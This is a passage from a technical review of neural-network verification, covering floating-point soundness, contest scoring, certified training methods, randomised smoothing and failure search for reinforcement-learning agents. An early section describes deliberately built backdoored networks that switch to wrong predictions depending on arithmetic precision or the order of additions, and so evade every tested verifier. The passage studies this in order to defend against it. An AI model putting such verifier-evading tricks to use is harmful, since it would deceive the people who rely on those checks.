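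Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity develop this argument in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A deployed network's output depends on the number format, the processor, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs the computer processes together), because these can change the precision or the order of additions. On parallel hardware, the order may even vary from one run to the next. A verifier that rounds outwards covers the deployed output if it uses the same format and the same order. With another order it can miss that output, as an example in slides from Continental (2026), a company that works with the University of Szeged on this problem, illustrates:

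| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval computed in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

A verifier that adds the two ones together before adding 2^53 gets an interval with a single value. If the deployed network adds them to 2^53 one at a time, it outputs 2^53, which lies outside that interval. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible sum either, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives it is NP-hard.

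They then built networks that exploit the gap, starting from an MNIST classifier trained to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1. An added neuron computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Other added neurons use this value to switch between correct and wrong predictions. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, while a second version was accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and inaccurate in 64-bit arithmetic.

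Three more networks behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images, and counted a backdoor as missed if the verifier certified at least one image.

| Network | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Verifier configurations that missed the backdoor |
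|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In PyTorch on a GPU, increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 raised Order1's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. All ten configurations also missed the backdoor triggered by numerical precision. A 64-bit verifier computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 as 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0, so the verifier's proof, though correct for the 64-bit network, does not apply to the 32-bit one.

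Somebody designed these networks to deceive, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a neuron like this. The result matters most to a buyer who verifies a network from a supplier they do not trust. In an honestly trained network, a change of environment usually shifts the output only slightly, so it affects whether the property holds only where the margin is already close to zero.

### When two computers disagree about a counterexample

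Such borderline cases occurred in the 2025 contest, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the contest in two ways. For the official ranking, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine. For the alternative, they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by no more than 10^−6.

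| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The total number of incorrect results rose because the looser rule accepted more counterexamples, and each one could overturn other tools' proofs. Every tool lost exactly as many credited proofs as it gained incorrect results. SobolBox, whose "proved" answers rest on a search, accounts for 382 of the 433 additional incorrect results. The other 51 came from tools that compute bounds.

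Some of those 51 proofs may have been correct. Suppose the example network with w = 1.2 has to satisfy its property up to x = 0.8999995. The smallest margin in that range is 0.0000005, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 10^−6, however, x = 0.8999995 counts as a counterexample, so a correct proof is counted as an "incorrect result".

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can earn points without refuting another tool's proof. Its input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample earns full points and overturns any contrary proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^−4, the counterexample earns full points but does not count against a tool that answered "proved". In the example, both tools would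 score.

This rule helps protect correct proofs, but it also helps protect false ones whose only known counterexamples are borderline. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that their reference program rounds numbers, so the result for a case very close to the boundary could still change with the software version.

The contest's count of incorrect results includes answers of "violated" without a valid counterexample, so it is not a count of false proofs. In 2026, the organisers marked 955 results from a new tool, Agate, as incorrect. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples.

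### Remedies

A proof-producing verifier writes a record of its proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the example network with w = 0.8, the record could be the line 0.25(x + 1) above the ReLU. The checker confirms that the line and the ReLU agree at x = −1 and x = 1. Since the ReLU's graph bends upwards, it cannot rise above the line between those points. The checker then substitutes the line into the margin to confirm the lower bound of 0.1, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If a bug in the verifier produced a bad record, the checker would reject it.

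Proofs are harder to produce for large problems. Elboher, Isac and colleagues report in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that existing proof-producing verifiers do not support abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one that covers its behaviour. Modern verifiers increasingly rely on abstraction to handle realistic networks. Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose a proof in two parts, one about the simpler network and one that connects it to the original. The contest's organisers describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof would concern the network as written, so it would not detect a backdoor that depends on the deployed arithmetic.

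A check that needs less computation compares ordinary runs of the network with the verifier's bounds. ACT does this for sampled inputs. If any value in a run falls outside its computed interval, the verifier has a bug. The check can find a bug even when the property is true. With w = 0.8, suppose that a faulty verifier reports a lower bound of 0.15 on the margin. Its answer of "proved" is correct, but a run at x = −1 gives a margin of 0.1, which exposes the error. Comparing numbers can therefore reveal bugs that comparing verdicts would miss. Loose bounds make the check less sensitive, since a wrong interval may still contain every sampled value. Despite this check, the organisers marked ten of ACT's own answers wrong in 2026.

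One way to address the deployment gap is to make the arithmetic predictable. Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so the order of additions does not matter as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Rounding errors in the other steps have a known limit, which a verifier can include in its bounds. The developer must then verify and deploy the fixed-point version, because converting the weights changes the function the network computes.

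Another option is to keep floating-point numbers but fix the format and the order of every operation, and have the verifier follow them exactly. This requires knowing every relevant detail of the hardware and software, including the batch size. The Continental slides describe two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, designed to remain sound when the order of operations changes.

Developers can also test the deployed system. All ten verifier configurations missed the backdoor that responds to precision, but an ordinary accuracy test on the affected system would show 0.11% instead of 98.11%. If an attack on the deployed network finds a margin below the verifier's lower bound, a bug, rounding or the deployment has invalidated the proof. This check only works if the attack calls the deployed implementation rather than the verifier's copy of the network.

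Verifiers are also useful for checking attacks. On the 2026 contest's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found violations that SuperSimple's attack had missed. A valid counterexample that an attack missed shows developers that the attack is too weak to support claims about similar networks.

Order3's accuracy was 98.11% in all eight environments, so no accuracy test there would have revealed its backdoor. A software update that changed the order of additions could still activate it. After such an update, the developer has to repeat the tests on the deployed system, and also the proof if it assumed a particular order.

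## Robust learning: training on attacks and training on bounds

When an attack or a verifier shows that the property fails, the developer needs different weights. Robust learning is the search for them.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the margin h shrinks. With two classes, the usual choice is

L = ln(1 + e^(−h)),

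which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Robust learning replaces the loss at each training input with the worst loss in the region around it:

minimise, over the weights, the average over training examples of the largest loss at any x′ in C(x).

Computing that largest loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to approximate it from one side or the other:

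loss at the attack's input ≤ worst loss in the region ≤ loss at the verifier's bound.

On the example network with w = 1.2, PGD from x = 0 ends at a margin of 0.1, the true minimum margin is −0.1, and interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound of −0.5. The corresponding losses are 0.64, 0.74 and 0.97. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point PGD finds (0.64), and certified training in its original form lowers the loss computed from the IBP bound (0.97).

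### Training on attacks

One step of adversarial training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD on each example against the current weights, and keep the perturbed input where the search ends.
3. Compute the loss at the perturbed inputs, using the original labels.
4. Treat the perturbed inputs as constants, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.

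Each update changes the weights, so the next batch needs new attacks. With 10 PGD steps, the number De Palma used, an update takes about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Suppose training can change only w in the example network, m(x) = 0.3 + 0.2x − w·ReLU(x − 0.5). PGD from x = 0 ends at x = −1. The hidden neuron outputs zero there, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is zero. Training therefore leaves w at 1.2 however long it runs. Every attack during training also fails, so the network appears robust to the developer.

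Random starting points solve the problem in this case. A quarter of them lead PGD to x = 1, where lowering w raises the margin. With a learning rate of 0.1, eight such updates take w from 1.2 to 0.995, just below the limit of 1. The other starts contribute nothing, so the repair takes about 32 updates on average.

The result of adversarial training thus depends on the attack. Kohli and colleagues cited this as a reason to seek training methods that need no attack, because a search for counterexamples often overestimates how well a model satisfies the required property.

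### Training on bounds

Certified training computes a lower bound on the margin and uses it in place of h in the loss. The bound must be fast to compute, because every update needs one, and have a useful gradient with respect to the weights. IBP meets both conditions.

For the example network, the IBP bound is 0.1 − 0.5w. Its slope in w is −0.5 everywhere, so training lowers w without first finding the failing inputs. But the bound is positive only when w is below 0.2, whereas the property holds whenever w is below 1.

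This excess can reduce accuracy. Suppose the network must also classify x = 1.5, which lies outside the region and belongs to the other class. The answer is correct only if the margin there, 0.6 − w, is negative, so w must exceed 0.6.

| w | Does the property hold? | Does IBP prove it? | Is x = 1.5 classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |

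Every w between 0.6 and 1 satisfies the property and classifies x = 1.5 correctly, but IBP cannot prove the property for any w that does both. A developer who insists on an IBP proof therefore has to accept a model that misclassifies x = 1.5.

Two techniques reduce the damage. The first is to raise ε gradually. In an untrained deep network, intervals for the full ε can grow so wide that the loss mostly rewards shrinking the weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes a common schedule. Training starts with a few passes through the data on the ordinary loss, then raises ε from zero, exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. The final value is sometimes larger than the ε used for testing. For a region of radius r around x = 0, the example network's IBP bound is 0.3 − 0.2r − w·ReLU(r − 0.5).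 With w = 1.2, the bound stays positive up to r = 0.64, so the strong pressure on w comes late in the ramp.

The other technique is to mix the attack's loss with the bound's loss. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a library that trains and tests the main methods under equal conditions, give the formula for one of the most effective mixtures, MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP.

Setting τ = 0 gives adversarial training and τ = 1 gives pure IBP training. In the example network, with PGD always starting at x = 0, only the IBP term acts on w. With τ = 0.1, the initial gradient is only 0.031, but that is enough to start lowering w.

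A related method, SABR, computes IBP bounds only for a small box around the input that the attack found. This keeps the intervals narrow, but the box can miss the failure. If PGD ends at x = −1 and the box's radius is λ times the region's, the box covers the inputs from −1 to −1 + 2λ. It reaches the hidden neuron's active range only if λ exceeds 0.75. Otherwise, w gets no gradient, just as in adversarial training.

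With pure IBP training, a loss below ln 2 on a two-class example means the bound is positive, which proves the property for that example. The mixed losses give no such guarantee, even for training examples.

### Why the loosest bound often trains best

A tighter bound seems better for the example network. The linear relaxation gives the network's exact minimum, so training on it would stop raising the bound at w = 0.8 and leave x = 1.5 correctly classified. On larger networks, however, training on tighter bounds has usually given worse results, and Mao and colleagues report that the least precise bound is still the most effective for training.

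One explanation is that tight bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider the network

0.2 − 0.3x + ReLU(x + b), for x from −1 to 1.

While b is negative, CROWN's quick rule places a line of slope 0 below the ReLU, and the bound is −0.1. When b reaches zero, the rule switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to −0.5. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop. IBP gives −0.1 on both sides of the switch. Optimising the slope would remove the jump but add many gradient steps to every update.

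Another explanation is that IBP training changes the network until IBP is accurate on it, so the looseness of IBP on networks trained without it matters less. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained with IBP have intervals close to the true output ranges, while training with other bounds does not have this effect.

IBP's tightness comes from restricting the weights, as with the limit of 0.2 in the example. Mao and colleagues measured this tightness as the width of the true range divided by the width of the IBP interval. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to zero, so IBP alone was very loose on them, but a strong verifier could still prove many of their properties by splitting. At large ε, the link between looseness and certified accuracy was much weaker, and reducing the restriction carelessly could lower certified accuracy. IBP's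 smooth loss is useful for training, but making the intervals fully tight often restricts the network too much.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method. Melis and colleagues built their method, AD-CERT, on the same library. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training.

| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
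|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Standard | 91.27% | not reported | not reported |
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (EDAC) | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
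| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The figures for the adversarially trained networks and AD-CERT come from AutoAttack, whereas Mao and colleagues tested IBP and MTL-IBP with PGD and the counterexample search inside their verifier.

The "about 0%" entries rest on little evidence. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds per image, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. De Palma's stronger test used 500 images at ε = 2/255, with up to 600 seconds each. The verifier proved robustness on 1.2% of the images for an adversarially trained network and on 64.4% for a network of the same design trained partly on bounds. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network did slightly better, with 73.26% against 70.71%.

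### How much is the model and how much the verifier

The certified accuracy of every network in the table is far below the 91.27% that standard training reaches on unaltered images. Part of each shortfall is certainly due to the network, because it misclassifies some unaltered images and an attack finds counterexamples for others. The rest consists of images that neither the attack nor the verifier has settled, and a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most this share.

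| ε | Training | Extra errors on unaltered images | Further errors under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 2.60 points | 16.26 points | about 72 points |
| 2/255 | IBP | 23.78 | 11.39 | 0.11 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 12.45 | 11.13 | 3.28 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 12.06 | 10.82 | 3.31 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 12.56 | 42.78 | about 36 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 42.76 | 13.03 | 0.20 |
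| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.99 | 18.26 | 0.61 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 37.58 | 17.00 | 0.85 |

For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, the model accounts for at least 23.6 of the 26.9 missing points (88%). At 8/255 it accounts for 99%. Better verifiers could recover little of this shortfall, so progress has to come from training. For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, the verifier could account for up to 79% of the shortfall, although AutoAttack may have missed counterexamples for some of the undecided images.

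These shares depend on the verification method. In the original MTL-IBP results, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, adding branch and bound to fast bounds raised the proved share from 51.35% to 63.24% at ε = 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at ε = 8/255.

Spending more time verifying each image has limited benefit. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10, the ranking of the best configurations stayed the same. The verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

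### Learning from a network that resists proof

Two methods from 2026 try to combine the accuracy of adversarial training with provable robustness. They use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for one that is easier to verify.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, first trains a teacher on attacks. It then trains a student of the same design with the loss

L = (1 − α)·KL(teacher at x, student at x_adv) + α·L_IBP.

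KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Running PGD against the student produces x_adv, while the teacher receives the unaltered image x. The student learns to give the same answer to a perturbed image as the teacher gives to the original, and the IBP term keeps the student's bounds tight.

The teacher's probabilities also limit the margin. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further. If the teacher gives 90% to one class and 5% to another, the ideal margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, and a larger one raises the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

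At ε = 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was 9.46 points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.02 points lower. But the student's certified accuracy was 65.08%, while the verifier had proved nothing for the ten images it tried on the teacher.

A student network needs perturbed images to learn robustness from its teacher. When Melis and colleagues trained a student only to copy its teacher on clean images, it scored 89.89% on clean images but 30.72% under AutoAttack, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. With perturbations of up to 8/255, a similar student scored 0.52% and its teacher 42.48%. A network given standard training has no robust teacher to copy, so it would probably do no better.

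De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. The loss penalises the squared distance from the teacher's values to the student's values at the attacked input and to their IBP bounds. Over six runs at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% accuracy on clean images and 64.43% certified accuracy, which is 2.4 points higher than AD-CERT on clean images and 0.65 points lower on certified accuracy.

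Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods directly and found a much larger difference, with certified accuracy of 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. They trained both with the same teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, which keeps the conditions equal but may not suit CC-Dist. With De Palma's own settings and teacher, most of the difference disappears. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow it.

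### The 2026 critique of these comparisons

Results in certified training depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the length of the ε ramp and the weight of the IBP term. Mao and colleagues found that published comparisons often gave older methods poor settings. Some implementations also handled batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, inconsistently. After they corrected the batch normalisation and tuned every method, the best recent method left 2.48% fewer images unproved than IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with 8.15% fewer before.

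Kaulen and colleagues go further and object to comparing single configurations. Some settings favor clean accuracy and others certified accuracy, so a researcher who reports only one configuration can make almost any method look good. They ran 300 training trials per method and compared the Pareto fronts. A Pareto front consists of the configurations for which no other configuration found is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

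| ε | Method | Clean / certified in CTBench | Clean / certified after the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that uses linear bounds for the last layer, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy, and the networks it trains became easier to prove robust. At 8/255, networks trained with plain IBP, from 2018, can be proved robust on as many images as those trained with the newer mixture, although the mixture keeps about three more points of clean accuracy in these configurations. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled.

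Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, since retraining with a different random seed can produce them. By this standard, AD-CERT's lead is small. Its 65.08% is 0.67 points above the best earlier figure from CTBench but only 0.54 above the retuned MTL-IBP, which also has slightly higher clean accuracy.

All of these figures are probably too high as well. Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At ε = 2/255, every front from the second search was worse than the one tuned on the test set. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but a developer should still expect lower accuracy on new data than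 the published tables show.

### One architecture, three training methods

By design, the contest's CORA benchmark isolates the effect of training. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that all have seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons. For each of three image collections, one network was trained with standard training, one with IBP training and one with set-based training. Because the layout is the same, any difference in what a verifier can prove for a given collection and region comes from the weights.

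Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) introduced the set-based method and trained these networks in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Their sets are zonotopes, which consist of a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Unlike a list of intervals, a zonotope records when two values depend on the same input. The loss has one part for the output set's position, which determines accuracy, and another for its size. IBP training computes its gradient from the worst output alone, whereas set-based training computes one for every output in the set and can pull them all towards the centre.

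On the example network, the zonotope places the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope 0.25, a vertical distance of 0.375 apart. The enclosed outputs then have a total width of

2·|0.2 − 0.25w| + 0.375w.

The zonotope is narrowest at w = 0.8, where it has width 0.3 and runs from 0.1 to 0.4, exactly the true range. The IBP interval has width 0.4 + 0.5w, which keeps falling until w = 0, where the hidden neuron has no effect. Shrinking the zonotope therefore leads to a weight that satisfies the property and still classifies x = 1.5 correctly, while shrinking the interval does not. This example is unusually favorable to the method, but it shows why a tighter set can restrict a network less.

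In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 127 of the 180 CORA properties and proved 25. At most 53 of the properties can be true, so it proved at least 47% of the true ones. SuperSimple proved nearly as many without any splitting, which fits Koller and colleagues' aim of making networks provable by fast methods. These totals combine the three training methods, so they do not show which one helped most.

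Measurements by Mao and colleagues suggest how training makes networks easier to verify. They fed 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image into a network and counted the ReLUs that switched between on and off. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the network trained with IBP had about a third as many switching ReLUs as the one trained with EDAC. A verifier has to split only on ReLUs that can switch. If training reduces their number from 30 to 10, the possible on/off combinations fall from about a billion to 1,024.

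### Randomised smoothing

A network can also receive a certificate without any bound on its neurons. Randomised smoothing, which Mao and colleagues credit to work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019, adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each input number. Suppose that the network chooses class y with probability p, and that p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns y for every perturbation shorter than

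R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst network that is compatible with p. That network returns y everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other side. The boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input to give the right probability. A shift of length d straight towards it lowers the probability of y to

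Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which reaches one half exactly when d = R. Any other network with the same p keeps y at least as probable after a shift of that length. The argument uses nothing about the network's layers, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from samples and uses a lower limit that holds with a stated confidence. Even if every sample returns the same class, the number of samples limits the radius:

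| Runs, all returning y | Lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence | Radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Using a hundred times as many runs raises the radius only from 0.62 to 0.95. Certification is even harder when some runs return another class. If the true p is 0.92, establishing that it exceeds 0.9 takes about 1,800 runs, while IBP takes the equivalent of about two.

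The formula is almost exact for the example network with w = 1.2. At x = 0, noise with σ = 0.25 changes the class only if it exceeds 0.9 or falls below −1.5. The first limit is 3.6 standard deviations away and the second is too far away to matter, so R is 0.9, the distance to the nearest counterexample. A thousand runs could certify a radius of at most 0.62. Smoothing also does not repair the failure between 0.9 and 1, because noisy copies of those inputs still mostly give the wrong class or split almost evenly between the classes.

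At a stated confidence of 99.9%, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 10,000 is at most ten. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it gives no guarantee for the original network deployed without the noise and the vote. The deployed vote also uses a finite sample, so it can return the wrong class when the class probabilities are close.

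R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, whereas ε limits the change to each number separately. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a Euclidean distance of about 55·ε. A radius of 0.32 therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ε of about 1.5/255, and covering 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. De Palma accordingly describes smoothing as most effective for Euclidean perturbations. Mao and colleagues add that studies of smoothing differ in their networks, training and noise, so comparing their accuracy figures may be unfair in the same ways as for certified training.

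### Why clean accuracy falls

Models trained the standard way classify 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 79% for adversarial training and about 54% for certified training, both at ε = 8/255. Researchers have offered several explanations for this drop in accuracy, and each probably applies to a different part of it.

Some of the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable. Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy can require different features. Suppose one strong feature predicts the class 90% of the time and no permitted perturbation can change it. Many weak features together predict the class 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all. A standard network reaches 99% accuracy by using the weak features, but a robust network must ignore them and can reach only 90%, however well it learns.

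That cannot easily explain the further loss from adversarial to certified training, because both aim at the same property with the same ε. A more likely cause is that loose bounds rule out networks that satisfy the property. In the example network, w = 0.8 satisfies the property, but IBP cannot prove it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, replacing pure IBP with the MTL-IBP mixture recovers 11 points of clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy by 8 points, so robustness did not require that part of the loss. The remaining difference is harder to explain because the true robustness of the adversarially trained network is unknown.

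Researchers have also blamed inactive neurons for IBP's lower accuracy. IBP training tends to switch neurons off, which narrows the intervals but leaves the network with less capacity. Mao and colleagues found mixed evidence for this explanation. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two more advanced methods switched off more neurons than IBP but were more accurate, so the number of inactive neurons alone does not determine accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the same methods kept more neurons active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10, all the certified methods struggled to keep neurons active at large ε.

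Robustness also depends on the images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. If the networks' failures were independent, almost no image would cause all six to fail, but 452 did. Some images may lie too close to another class for any method to protect them. At ε = 0.1, where this is rare, MTL-IBP reached 99.18% accuracy on clean MNIST images, compared with 99.50% for standard training, and a certified accuracy of 98.37%.

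The choice of network also affects certified accuracy. SortNet, whose figures Melis and colleagues include in their comparison, uses neurons that measure distances instead of ReLUs. Its construction guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input number, so a margin above 2ε at the original image proves that no perturbation up to ε can change the prediction. At 8/255, SortNet reached 54.84% accuracy on clean images. Its certified accuracy was 40.39%, more than four points above the best ReLU network. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 56.94%, slightly above plain IBP but well below MTL-IBP and AD-CERT. The plateau near 35% at large ε therefore reflects how researchers build and train ReLU networks, and higher certified accuracy is possible on CIFAR-10.

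## Agents and controllers: failures that build up over many steps

A controller's output affects its next input, unlike an image classifier's. A steering command moves the car, and the network then has to steer from the new position. Engineers call this a closed loop. The property usually concerns a whole run, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. The region is then a set of starting states and any outside disturbances the engineer allows, and the margin of a run is the lowest margin at any of its steps.

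A property of one decision may not settle such a question. Suppose the example network controls a position x that must stay between −1 and 1, and its output is the distance moved in one step:

next x = x + m(x).

| Step | Position with w = 1.2 | Position with w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.086 |

The network with w = 0.8 satisfies the original property, m(x) > 0 for every x from −1 to 1, but the position leaves the permitted range at step 4. The network with w = 1.2 violates that property, but no run that starts in the range leaves it. For x from −1 to 0.5, the next position is 1.2x + 0.3, which lies between −0.9 and 0.9. For x above 0.5, the next position is always 0.9. The negative output near x = 1, which was a failure for the classifier, moves the position back from the edge of the range here.

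The loop can also amplify or remove errors. Below x = 0.5, each step multiplies the distance between two runs by 1.2, so runs that start at −1 and −0.99 are 0.036 apart after seven steps. With w = 1.2, both runs then reach 0.9 and the difference disappears, but many physical systems have no such correction. Rare mistakes also become likely over a long run. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, a run of 10,000 steps fails 63% of the time.

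### Finding the runs that fail

Random testing takes a lot of computation here because each test is a whole run. Kohli and colleagues describe two alternatives for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The first optimises the starting conditions to lower the agent's expected reward. It needs only the reward from each run, not a gradient. The second trains a model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure.

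Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for maze layouts that made agents fail. The agents saw each maze in 3D from the inside and, on average, found the goal about as well as people did. The search produced mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which the agents failed to find the goal at all. Kohli and colleagues add that failure remained likely after many of the walls were removed, and that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high chance of failure. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with a very different network design, so comparing two agents would not reliably have exposed them.

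Direct optimisation works best when runs differ in their scores, because the optimiser can keep changes that lower the reward even slightly. If a run can only pass or fail, and it fails once in 100,000 attempts, nearly every run gives the same result, so the optimiser can't use the results to choose which changes to keep.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoided this problem by using data from the agent's training. Early versions of an agent fail often, and they may fail in situations that are still difficult for the final version. The researchers recorded whether each version failed from the starting conditions it was given, then trained a network to predict failure from the version and the starting condition. To test the final agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated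 this until it failed.

They tried the method on a simulated car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated human body, which fails if it falls over. The table gives the median over five agents for each task, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Expected runs to find a failure, random testing | Expected runs, with the predictor | Saving in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
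| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

The median failure rates were therefore about 0.1% and 0.0009%. A random tester needs about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, which is more than the 300,000 runs it took to train the agent. A developer who used fewer runs for testing than for training might have seen no failures.

The savings in time are smaller because training the predictor also takes time. With that training included, Uesato and colleagues found a failure 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during the agent's training. This method needs no predictor and usually beat random testing on the humanoid, taking a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned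 to handle those cases and still failed in others.

A predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. Testing only risky cases would exaggerate the rate, so testers give less weight to failures in cases they chose more often than those cases normally occur. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, with a 9% chance of a crash, and the rest have a 0.01% chance, for an overall rate of 0.1%. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from choosing cases in proportion to their normal frequency multiplied by the square root of their risk. Hard tracks then make up 23% of the tests, and 2.1% of tests end in a crash. The tester multiplies each crash on a hard track by 0.043 and each crash on an easy one by 1.29, so the average over all tests is again 0.1%.

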